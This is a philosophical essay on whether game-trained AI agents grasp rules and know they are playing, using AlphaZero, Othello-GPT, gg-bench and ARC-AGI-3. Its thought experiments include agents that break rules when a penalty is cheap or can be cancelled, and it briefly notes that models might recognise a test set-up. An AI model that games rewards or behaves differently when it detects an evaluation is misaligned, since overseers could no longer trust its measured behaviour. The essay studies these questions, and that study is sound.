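The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that playing chess takes more than a trained tendency to move correctly. He gave his account in *Having Thought*, and Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets it out. In this account, chess players have *mundane skills*, such as recognising a rook, moving it, or seeing that a king is in check. They also have *constitutive skills*, the ability to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules.

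Gustafsson's *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess* discusses an example that shows why players need a way to identify a piece besides how it moves. A piece that started on c1 moves to b3. If "bishop" meant only "piece that moves diagonally", we could equally say that a bishop had moved illegally or that a knight had moved legally. Players can call the move illegal because the piece's starting square identifies it as a bishop.

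In Haugeland's terms, a chess player has made two mundane findings, that a piece is a bishop and that it moved like a knight. Either could be right by itself, but her constitutive skill lets her recognize that they can't both be. She then has to find out whether she misremembered the starting square or misread the move, or whether her opponent cheated. Haugeland thought that players can be wrong about the pieces only because they can recognize such conflicts. This requires the player to insist on the rules, an attitude he describes as "a resolve not to stand for it". If she instead accepted that bishops sometimes move like knights, no observation could count against another.

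He added that the rules must exclude things a player could recognise if they happened. AlphaZero's network never receives a position produced by an illegal move and never has a chance to choose one. The code around it detects illegal moves, but it has no stake in the rules and would enforce different ones if a programmer edited it, for example to let bishops move like knights.

The fact that the agent never uses constitutive skills doesn't by itself show that it lacks them. Many people have played chess only on websites that block illegal moves, yet most would protest if an opponent across a real table moved a bishop like a knight. They have learned from other parts of their lives what it is for a move to be against the rules. AlphaZero learns only from playing the game, and nothing in that training rewards it for developing this ability.

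### An agent that pays for illegal moves

Suppose programmers remove the filter from noughts and crosses. Marking an occupied square now ends the game with a reward of −0.5, while an ordinary loss still gives −1. The agent can break the rule but receives a penalty when it does, and after enough games it will usually avoid occupied squares.

But when O has a fork, X's expected return is −1 for every legal move and −0.5 for an illegal one, so the agent marks an occupied square. A penalty of −2 would stop this, but only by making the illegal move's expected return lower than that of the legal moves. The agent would still treat it as a bad move, like the bottom left square in the familiar position, rather than as something that isn't a move at all.

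People sometimes treat rules as prices too. A footballer may stop a certain goal with his hand and accept the red card. He would also protest if an opponent did the same, which suggests a better test: how the agent responds to a violation by someone else. Suppose X takes the middle right square in the familiar position, and O then writes a nought over the cross at the top of the middle column:

```
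   After X's move       After O's reply
    X | X | .            X | O | .
    O | O | X            O | O | X
    . | O | X            . | O | X
```

A child would object at once. The board shows four noughts and three crosses although X began, so O must have had an extra turn. If the scoring code checks only for lines, it finds three noughts in the middle column and gives X −1. The penalised agent can't object, and nothing in its training has taught it to tell an opponent's cheating from a fair loss.

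The programmers could add a command that means "object" and reward the agent for using it correctly, but objecting would then be just another move that brings reward. A more revealing experiment would train the agent to object only to overwriting, then let its opponent take two turns in a row. If the agent also objected to the extra turn, even when that turn helped the agent, it would have learned something about what the rules require of everyone.

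### An agent that predicts legality

Another network might learn to output, for each square, the probability that a move there is legal. It would come closer to a constitutive skill, since it could flag O's overwriting as very improbable, but it would lack the resolve to hold to the rule. Suppose it gives the overwriting a probability of 0.001, and that move then turns up in its training data. Haugeland's player would keep the rule and reject the move, but training treats the gap of 0.999 as the network's error and revises the rule by making such moves more probable.

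Revising standards isn't always a fault. Jackman objects that Haugeland's account makes constitutive standards correct by definition, because it treats anyone who changes them as having changed the game. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say there had never been any cats, whereas Jackman thinks we would have discovered that we were wrong about cats. People can be wrong about which standards fit the world, and they revise their standards to match it.

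Jackman allows that Haugeland may be right about actual games like chess, but his objection seems to apply to anyone still learning one. A beginner who sees her first *en passant* capture, in which a pawn takes another pawn that has just passed it, may protest that it's illegal. When someone shows her the rulebook, she learns that she was wrong about chess, and she goes on playing the same game. A competent learner may therefore refuse or accept a surprising move, depending on the evidence. By contrast, training changes the predicting network after every surprising move, and no move changes it once its weights are fixed.

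### Whether rules need a community

The beginner settles the matter by asking other people or reading a book they wrote. Wittgenstein held that nobody can obey a rule privately, because thinking one was obeying it would then be the same as obeying it. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, draws on Sellars and Haugeland to argue that following rules requires resilience and a tendency to keep adjusting one's behaviour to that of others in a community.

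In self-play, the second player is a copy of the first. Both have the same weights and make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

A community can't decide every case by agreement, though. If two players and a referee all overlook an illegal move, it was still illegal. Other people are needed to establish which rules are in force, and after that everyone present can be wrong about a particular move. For game-playing programs, people do this by correcting the software. When Straka and colleagues checked their Generals.io simulator against real games, any discrepancy would have obliged them to change the simulator. The agent had no part in that exchange. Reiland, in *Constitutive Rules*, suggests that accepting a rule includes being disposed to judge one's own and other people's actions by it, and no self-play agent described so far does this. (Accepting rules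 for the sake of play is a further step.)

### Networks that learn only which moves are legal

Huemer mentions a character in a Stefan Zweig story who might have learned chess by watching two silent players. Researchers have done something similar with Othello, using networks that receive no reward and are not trained to win. In Othello, a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs.

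In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of squares, such as "F5", and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules, the shape of the board or the colours of the discs. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this, because the team also picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and found that a network trained on the rest still made only 0.02% errors on the full range of games.

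The team then tested whether the board state could be read from the network's internal activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, but slightly more complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Later work found that linear probes succeed if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white.

To check that the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

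Work since then has mostly supported this picture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as a test case for a general account of understanding, where what has to be understood is how the board changes and which limits apply to legal moves.

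### Legal moves from an incoherent model

A program can make very few illegal moves and still have a poor grasp of the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

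They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognise continuations that are legal in only one. These two positions, with O to move, show why the next move isn't enough:

```
      A               B
  X | X | .       X | O | .
  . | O | .       . | X | .
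  . | . | .       . | . | .
```

The same six squares are empty in positions A and B, so the same six moves are legal. Suppose O takes the middle left and X the top right. This completes the top row for X in A, so no further move is legal, but the game continues in B. A network that tracked only which squares were occupied would predict the legal moves perfectly in both original positions, but it would go wrong two moves later because occupancy alone doesn't show that the game has ended in A and not in B.

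Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello, logic puzzles and New York taxi routes could score very well on the usual measures even when their implicit picture of the domain was far from accurate. The taxi models proposed a valid turn nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, and their routes broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

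In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks small new tasks. For each task, they assigned every position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. A network that relies on a representation of the board should give the same label to move sequences that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to different positions. The Othello networks instead tended to group positions with the same legal next moves. A noughts-and-crosses network with this tendency would treat A and B alike.

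This doesn't contradict the experiments of Li and colleagues, whose edits show that the network's internal representation of the board affects which moves it predicts. The network may compute the board to find the legal moves, but keep mainly the legal moves in a form useful for new tasks. Its grasp of the domain would then be narrow and tied to the one task it was trained on.

Li and colleagues also ran their editing experiment on positions that no legal game could produce. The network averaged only 0.06 errors in predicting which moves would be legal there, slightly fewer than on possible boards. This is impressive evidence that it learned a general procedure for finding legal moves. The result also shows that this procedure is far from Haugeland's constitutive skill, since a player with that skill would ask how such a position could have come about.

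## What it takes to play a game and to know that one is playing

A referee can insist on the rules of a game without playing it. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that what makes someone a player is her reason for accepting the rules. A high-jumper could get over the bar more easily with a ladder, but she doesn't use one, because then she wouldn't be high-jumping.

### Suits's definition

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, gave an early version of his definition, and he revised it in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). The revised version has four parts. *Playing with Art in Suits’ Utopia* lists them with their technical names, in which "lusory" means "to do with play":

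- The *prelusory goal* is a state of affairs that one can describe apart from the game. In noughts and crosses, it is having three of one's own marks in a line.
- The *lusory means* are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit, here marking one empty square per turn.
- The *constitutive rules* prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Without them, X could draw three crosses at once.
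- The *lusory attitude* is the players' acceptance of these rules because the rules make the activity possible.

Suits's short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The prelusory goal must differ from winning. Nobody can win at chess by breaking its rules, so if winning were the only goal, the rules wouldn't exclude any easier way of reaching it. Suits therefore looked for a goal that a cheat could also reach, and proposed a position of the pieces in which the opponent's king is immobilised. Someone could reach that position by sliding a knight along a diagonal, though she would no longer be playing chess.

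Suits illustrates the lusory attitude with a man in a labyrinth of paper walls. If the man just wants to be outside and would rather not damage the walls, he accepts a lift when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter. But if he wants to get out by finding his way through, he declines the lift. He might walk the same route in either case until the friend arrives.

In 1967 Suits required this attitude to be the player's only reason for accepting the rules. *Games are not cooperative* explains that he later allowed other reasons, as long as this attitude was among them, and held that it was sufficient on its own. So a professional who plays for money can still be playing, and a reward does not by itself prevent an agent from playing.

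### What a self-play agent has accepted

An AlphaZero-style agent trained to play noughts and crosses, with the usual filter on illegal moves, regularly gets three marks in a line. It is less clear that it has this as a goal apart from winning. In training, every line came from legal moves and won the game, so the agent never had to distinguish getting a line from winning.

The rules also exclude easier ways to win. Anyone with access to the program's memory could write three ones in a row into the input grid for X. The agent never had this option and may not represent it, so it hasn't given it up. Suits described work as seeking the most efficient means available to a goal, which fits how the agent chooses moves. It also fits a strong chess player if we count only legal moves as available, but she has other means that she doesn't use. Even on a website that blocks illegal moves, she could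 secretly ask an engine for advice.

Removing the filter and penalising illegal moves would give the agent illegal moves to forgo, but not the lusory attitude. The penalised agent would resemble Smith, a character in *The Grasshopper* who obeys a rule of a race without being in it. In the story, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, and the quickest route goes through B. An official tells him that a rule forbids going through B, although B is perfectly safe. Smith complies, then asks another traveller, Jones, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he wants to get from A to C without going through B, and to do so before Robinson does.

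Suppose the penalised agent can issue a command that cancels the penalty for the rest of the game. Once it learns what the command does, the agent should use it whenever an illegal move would help, much as Smith tries to have his rule revoked. By Suits's definition, two copies of this agent can complete a game of noughts and crosses without either of them playing it.

Someone can also know that an activity is a game without playing it properly. Suits calls people "triflers" if they follow the rules but don't pursue the goal, as the father does when he helps his daughter win. Cheats pursue the goal but ignore the rules, and a card cheat knows that the others are playing. So an agent's lack of the lusory attitude doesn't settle whether it could recognise a game.

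### Playing for the sake of the struggle

C. Thi Nguyen (2017), in *Philosophy of Games*, observes that games, as Suits describes them, invert the usual relation between means and ends. In practical life we choose means to reach an end we value, but in a game we take on an end for the sake of going through the means.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play. In *achievement play*, a player tries to win because she values winning or something it brings. In *striving play*, she adopts the aim of winning so that she can experience the struggle for it. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen argues that a game's rules and goals specify a form of agency for the player to adopt. When friends open a new board game, they read the rules to find out what to care about that evening, such as money or captured territory. They stop caring about it when they put the game away. Nguyen calls such aims "disposable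 ends".

If a self-play agent pursues anything, it resembles an achievement player. An agent that seeks the highest average reward would always choose an opponent who moves at random over an even match, though many people would find such games dull.

Programmers can't fix this simply by rewarding the struggle. Suppose they add a bonus, *b*, for every further move after the present one, and X is to move in the familiar position:

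```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

Taking the top right square wins at once and earns 1. Taking the middle right leads to a draw after two more moves and earns 2*b*. If *b* is more than 0.5, the agent turns down the win to prolong the game. A striving player would take the top right square, because she really is trying to win while she plays. Her wish for a good struggle affects which games and opponents she chooses.

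An agent might come closer to playing a game if it had two parts, one that picked games for their difficulty and another that tried to win them. DeepMind's XLand agents, trained on many games, already pursue whatever goal they are given and drop it when they are given the next one. But they have no further purpose in taking on those goals.

The philosopher Camp objects that disposable ends are common outside games, since people also take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are distinctive in how they control which reasons carry over between the game and the rest of life. For example, a man may be very fond of his sister and still not treat that as a reason to spare her queen in chess. If Nguyen is right, striving play requires an agent both to switch aims and to keep the reasons that apply in a game apart from its other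 reasons.

### How animals signal play

Players don't need language to mark that border. In *A Theory of Play and Fantasy*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1954) describes watching two young monkeys at a zoo. Their movements resembled a fight, but he could see that they weren't fighting, and the monkeys evidently could too. He concluded that play is possible only among creatures that can exchange signals with the message "this is play". On his analysis, a playful nip stands for a bite but doesn't signal what a real bite would, such as an attack.

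Animals also hold back while they play. According to the Peabody Essex Museum's *The (Neuro)science Behind Play*, an animal that gains the advantage in a play fight may briefly give it up. Bonobos compete to reach each other's shoulders, and bite gently when they succeed. This looks like the preference for less efficient means that Suits describes. But it doesn't show that the bonobos hold back to make the play fight possible, since the tendency to hold back may be inherited.

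Observers can easily read too much into such behaviour. In *Social play*, Bekoff and Allen quote Charles Darwin's report that Pierre Huber saw ants chasing and pretending to bite each other, "like so many puppies". To test whether an animal distinguishes play from fighting, experimenters could compare its responses to the same nip with and without a play signal beforehand. If it keeps playing after the signal but fights back without it, a simple switch between two modes of response could explain the difference, so the result would show only a very limited form of knowing that one is playing.

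AlphaZero lacks even this. It does nothing in earnest that capturing a knight could stand for, the way a playful nip stands for a real bite. The two copies that play each other don't need a signal that they are playing, because every move they make is part of a game.

### The argument from lack of contrast

This suggests a general argument that a game-trained agent could never know it is playing:

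1. To know that an activity is a game, an agent must distinguish it from what is not a game.
2. The agent's whole world is the game.
3. Therefore the agent cannot know that it is playing.

The historian Johan Huizinga's account of play supports the demand for a contrast. He thought that players are conscious that play is "different" from "ordinary life" (quoted in The Daily Ant's *Philosophy Phridays*, 2017), and he compared playing to stepping into a "magic circle" where actions don't have their usual consequences. Critics object that games can have consequences outside the circle, as with gambling and the status athletes gain from sport. But a gambler who loses his house at cards still knows that an ace has its value only within the game.

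The meaning of "distinguish" is less clear. It could mean that the agent must have experienced something other than the game, or only that it must be able to represent an alternative. The first requirement seems wrong, because people know they are alive without ever having experienced being dead.

Imagine a girl who grows up in a walled village where everyone spends the day racing from one gate to another by a long path around the edge. Nobody has told her that this is a game, and she has never seen anyone do anything else. At first she wouldn't know. One day she notices that she could reach the gate sooner by walking across the middle, and that nothing dangerous is there. If she then finds that the others avoid the middle only because crossing it would spoil the race, she has worked out most of Suits's definition for herself. The contrast she needed was between the permitted route and an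 easier one, and she could draw it without leaving the village. (She would also have to rule out other explanations, such as a religious duty to stay on the path.)

*Games are not cooperative* questions the idea of a contrast in another way, by asking why we treat the lusory attitude as a departure from people's normal state. Perhaps it is the normal state, and society imposes the serious attitude. People could then play without stepping out of ordinary life, but they wouldn't necessarily know they were playing. Suits's grasshopper has a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary business. A carpenter in the dream follows the rules of his trade because he thinks people need houses, so it is hard to see how he could have the lusory attitude.

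The game is the whole world for some agents, but not for all. An agent that plays many games can learn that touching a purple cube counts as success in one game and is irrelevant in another. It then has evidence, which the girl in the village lacked, that goals and rules hold only within a particular game. But it has compared games only with other games, and might treat their differences as ordinary changes in the world, like changes in the weather.

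Suppose an agent controls a robot in a house, where it has to keep its battery charged and can also play noughts and crosses on a board. When the battery runs low, it can leave the game, recharge, and return to find the position unchanged. This agent has the information to learn that crosses on the board don't affect its battery, and that crosses on a calendar don't count towards a line. The house could be a simulation, because the contrast is between the game and the rest of what the agent does, just as people would still know that chess is a game if the universe turned out to be simulated.

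Being able to leave a game gives information about where the game ends, but it isn't what makes the activity a game. Suits rejected the idea that a player must always be able to put something else ahead of the game. One of his examples is George, a golfer so devoted to golf that he leaves his wife and six children destitute. George knows what he is doing to them and doesn't regard it as a reason to stop. Suits argues that although golf has taken over George's life, it is still a game.

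AlphaZero's network is close to the agent that the argument describes, because it carries nothing over from one game to the next. It probably doesn't represent noughts and crosses or chess *as* a game, because its inputs include nothing to contrast the game with and its training never requires such a contrast. But this is a fact about one network and its training, and it gives no reason to think that the agent in the house couldn't learn the difference.

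### The argument that machines cannot play at all

An argument from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view, would exclude even the agent in the house. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When people play, their thoughts are directed at things such as the board, the opponent and the aim, which philosophers call *intentionality*. They also use their bodies and senses, and share the experience with other players.
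2. Machines have no intentionality, no living body and no experience to share.
3. Therefore machines only simulate playing.

Supporters of the argument compare playing chess against a computer to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, which is good practice but isn't tennis. After AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0, he also said that it was like playing against a wall, but his reason was that people sometimes make very big mistakes and the program doesn't (Heaven, 2016, *Cleverness isn’t everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*). Unlike a wall, AlphaGo also uses search to choose moves by where they lead.

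The social part of the argument is stronger. *Rational Play?* (Feenberg, 2016) describes games as collaborative performances in which players need each other and observe standards of sportsmanship. The Peabody Essex Museum's *The Trouble with Losing at Chess* claims that a chess machine is not playing "in any recognizable human sense". It also claims that human programmers and past grandmasters remain hidden in the machine's circuits, a description that fits Deep Blue better than AlphaZero.

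The premise that machines have no intentionality assumes the argument's conclusion. Some proponents classify people's mental states as intentional and a machine's states as computational, as if no state could be both. But Searle and his critics disagreed about whether a computational state can be about something, and choosing labels can't settle that question. Calling the machine's play a "simulation" also presupposes that it isn't real play.

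Phenomenology can't fill this gap, because it describes what playing is like for the person doing it. Fan Hui is an authority on how it felt to face AlphaGo, but that feeling isn't evidence about what AlphaGo's internal states represent. Supporters sometimes add that machines cannot play *yet*, but that is a claim about present machines and requires evidence from them.

Requiring shared experience also gives strange results. If a woman played chess by post for ten years and then learned that her opponent was a program, it would follow that she had never played any of those games, even though she planned her attacks, kept to the rules and was upset when she lost. People who play the card game patience would not be playing a game either. Suits's definition gives a better answer in both cases, because a player's own attitude can make her a player whether or not anyone else is playing.

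Embodiment matters more in some games than in others. Tennis consists of bodily skills, but a paralysed woman can play chess by telling a friend where to put the pieces. A defender of the argument could reply that she still has a body and experiences the game through it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what her body contributes to playing chess, so the argument then depends on the claim that playing requires experience, which needs a separate defence.

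It seems right to conclude, more weakly, that present game programs don't play as people do. Suits's definition supports the same conclusion about self-play agents and shows what would have to change for them to play as people do.

### What an agent would need, and how to test for it

The tests in the table are for an agent that, like the one in the house, has aims outside the game. They use a version of noughts and crosses that doesn't filter out illegal moves.

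| What the agent needs to do | Test | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the goal from winning | Show it a line that X completed by writing over a nought | It recognises the line but doesn't treat the game as won |
| Represent easier means that the rules exclude | Have it predict the result if X marks two squares in one turn | It predicts the completed line and treats the turn as illegal |
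| Distinguish moves from other events | Let a vacuum cleaner bump the table and shift a cross | It puts the cross back instead of replying as if to a move |
| Distinguish the game from the same actions in earnest | Connect the squares to the heating, so that each mark switches on a heater, and give it a way to find this out | It takes the heating into account, and returns to normal play when the connection is cut |
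| Forgo easier means for the sake of the game | Offer a command that completes any line of three, both on the board and on a row of lamps that unlocks the charger | It uses the command on the lamps but not in the game |
| Take on an aim and put it away | Leave it with spare crosses after a game, then start one in which completing a line loses | It stops making lines, then pursues the new aim |

An agent can know that it is playing without passing all of these tests equally well. A cheat would use the command on the board and still know that he was playing a game. Declining the command is evidence of the lusory attitude, which an agent needs to play in Suits's full sense. But an agent might also decline because it didn't understand the command, which is why the tests include the lamps. They correspond to the labyrinth in which the man accepts the helicopter.

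The tests would lose most of their value if designers trained the agent on them directly. An agent that had lost reward for using the command on the board would avoid it for Smith's reason. The designers would need to let it learn what the command does elsewhere, keep the command out of its training games, and then offer it for the first time during a game. Even then, one refusal could be a habit of using only the usual moves. Refusals across many games, each with a different shortcut, would be harder to explain that way. (Agents trained on human writing might instead recognise the set-up as a test.)

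AlphaZero's network can't take most of these tests, because it has no inputs for a heater or a lamp and can only act by making a move in its game. An animal might pass some of the tests and fail others. A bonobo that bites gently in play and hard in a fight can tell play biting from real biting, but it would probably see no significance in a cross written over a nought.

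## Language models that can describe the game they are in

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Rulebooks, novels and forum arguments teach it much that AlphaZero's network never needed, such as what noughts and crosses is called, why people play it, and that a father might lose to his daughter on purpose. It has this concept of a game before any developer gives it a reward. It can also take new aims from its instructions. If someone changes the target in the number game from 15 to 16, they can tell the model in one sentence, whereas the noughts-and-crosses network had no input for the change.

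A language model may describe a game perfectly and still play it badly. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is closer to understanding the game than a self-play agent that plays it very well but can't describe it.

### Experience or text

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think experience gives an agent something that text can't. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicts that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from what happens when they act.

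They also argue that someone who judges an answer before anyone has tried it can reward only what people already recognise as good. A cake recipe, for example, may read well and still make a bad cake. Similarly, in chess, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 where a grandmaster had preferred e3. A reward based on his opinion might have trained AlphaZero out of the idea, which a reward based on the result of the game could not have done. The Decoder connects the essay with what Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in 2019, that the biggest advances have come from systems with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power.

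Sutton makes a stronger claim about knowledge in his slides for a Deep RL Course, which define goals in terms of reward and include the slogan "to know is to predict experience". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no real goal because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. By this standard, AlphaZero's value estimate counts as knowledge because game results correct it, while a language model's statement that three in a row wins is second-hand. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

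Critics reply that reward without concepts produces only skill. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, attributes superhuman performance in Go to shortcuts based on memorising and retrieving. That is too strong a claim about self-play agents in general, given the evidence that some of them look ahead and represent threats. But KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, and the Breakout agents that failed when the game changed slightly, are the kind of failure the critics mean. The foundation also holds that language models trained only to predict text can do little more than retrieve and blend patterns they have seen, and that even the newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reason well only where they have a lot of knowledge.

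Both sides should therefore be interested in how a language model does at a game that nobody has written about.

### Written rules against a million steps of practice

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) pitted language models directly against agents trained by self-play. They had OpenAI's model o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for each, then trained an agent on each game by self-play for a million steps. They removed games that crashed, never ended or gave a better player too little advantage. The remaining 126 games make up a benchmark called gg-bench.

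One of the games, Isolation, uses a line of 13 squares. The players take turns claiming a square that is not next to any claimed square, and whoever leaves the opponent without a move wins. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square, number 7, and then mirroring every reply, for example answering 3 with 11. Claiming 7 rules out 6 and 8, so moves on one side never affect the other and the mirrored square is always available. Someone who understands why this works can also win on a line of 15 squares, or 101. A self-play agent might learn the same winning moves, but it could not play on a longer line because its network only accepts 13 squares as input.

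The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves with an explanation of each. They played 30 games against each opponent. Models that had to answer immediately won between 7% and 10% of their games. The three reasoning models won between 31% and 36%, and o1, which had invented the games, won the most.

These are poor results against a modest opponent. For each game, Verma and colleagues compared versions of the agent from different points in training and chose the loser of the most one-sided pairing as the opponent. The winner beat it 91% of the time on average. So a model could have the complete rules in writing and still usually lose to an agent that a slightly more trained version would have beaten.

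The result supports Silver and Sutton on one point, since practice gave the agents something that reading the rules did not give the models. It is weaker evidence that the models failed to understand the rules. The agents also used a search that tried 100 continuations before every move, while the first group of models had to answer with only a move number. That is like testing AlphaZero's network without its search. The reasoning models, which had room to work things out, did about four times as well as the first group. In a game that Verma and colleagues describe, o1 made a bad trade and left its home territory undefended. It knew its goal but did not foresee the consequences of its moves, which is a gap in its grasp of the domain.

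The games are also not especially novel. When the team used an older model, GPT-4o, to invent them, only ten of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were close variants of noughts and crosses. All the models that played date from 2024 or early 2025, so their win rates don't show how well current models could play.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, withholds the rules and the aim as well. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level, though none had seen it before.

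The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. In practice, the foundation stops a model after five times as many actions as the person needed, so a model that completes a level scores at least 4% for it. Later levels count for more than early ones.

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that connects it to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table lists scores for the two harnesses separately.

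| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The July score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September scores come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first column is not perfectly uniform because the foundation reworded its standard prompt in the meantime, as it mentioned in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists similarly high scores for models from November: 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. It doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the others probably belong in the second column too.

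Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The gap between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% seems to be mostly due to memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, more than it scored at maximum effort without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A person who kept forgetting the reasons for her moves would do badly at these games however well she understood them, so the low scores from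 before September probably understate what the models could work out.

### What it takes to score well

A program can complete levels without any idea of the aim. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing. It keeps a map of visited states and systematically tries actions it hasn't tried yet. On an early version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

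Astra used far fewer actions than systematic exploration would take, though. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A player can't use so few actions without forming some idea of what the level requires before reaching the end. Astra's notes, which ARC Prize published in part, look like a record of such ideas. They list objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand the model made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where Astra could write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

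That is a world model in the sense used for MuZero, except that Astra wrote it in notes people can read. MuZero learned its hidden states over a great many games, while Astra assembled its model during a single attempt, with its weights fixed. The notes can still mislead, because a network might write a sensible note without using it to choose a move. Researchers could check by altering one rule in the notes, such as the direction in which a mechanism extends, and seeing whether the next moves go wrong accordingly. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) also lets researchers compare human guesses with the models' records, because it collects what people say aloud while they work out ARC-AGI-3 games.

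Of the agents discussed so far, these language models come closest to understanding their task. Each game has its own aim, which the model has to discover, pursue and then drop for the next game. The XLand agents received their goals as an input, whereas ARC-AGI-3's original prompt told the model only that it was playing a game and should win. Because the prompt mentioned a game, the benchmark can't show that a model recognises one without being told. A model that writes "this is a puzzle game" in its notes is partly repeating the prompt.

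It is harder to say how general the ability is. The ARC Prize Foundation warned in March that a developer could train a model on many imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, and it tries to discount systems trained this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions a private puzzle benchmark on which Opus 5 improved less when familiar rules appeared in unfamiliar combinations. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside researchers doubt that Astra's scores demonstrate general intelligence, and ARC Prize stresses that its games are small and predictable, with definite endings.

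The scores don't settle the dispute between experience and text, because the successful systems were trained on both and nobody has separated the contributions. There was no text about these particular games, so the models had to learn from what happened when they acted, as Sutton would want. But an agent with random weights could hardly have done so in so few actions. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, and such an agent would get no reward to learn from until it solved one. The language model starts with ideas about obstacles, keys, guards and goals, many of them presumably from human writing. Its developers then used rewards to train it to reason at length.

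### Self-play with a head start

Developers have also applied self-play to language models. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model sets itself small programming puzzles and solves them. An ordinary program runs the code and checks the answers, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for setting puzzles that are neither trivial nor impossible for it. In SPIRAL (2025), a model plays noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, and learns from who wins. SPIRAL reports that the model also got better at mathematics problems it had not practised.

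The "zero" in the first name means that people supplied no practice problems for this stage of training. The word meant something different in AlphaZero, whose network began with random weights. Both language-model projects began with models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, including code, mathematics and, almost certainly, a good deal about noughts and crosses.

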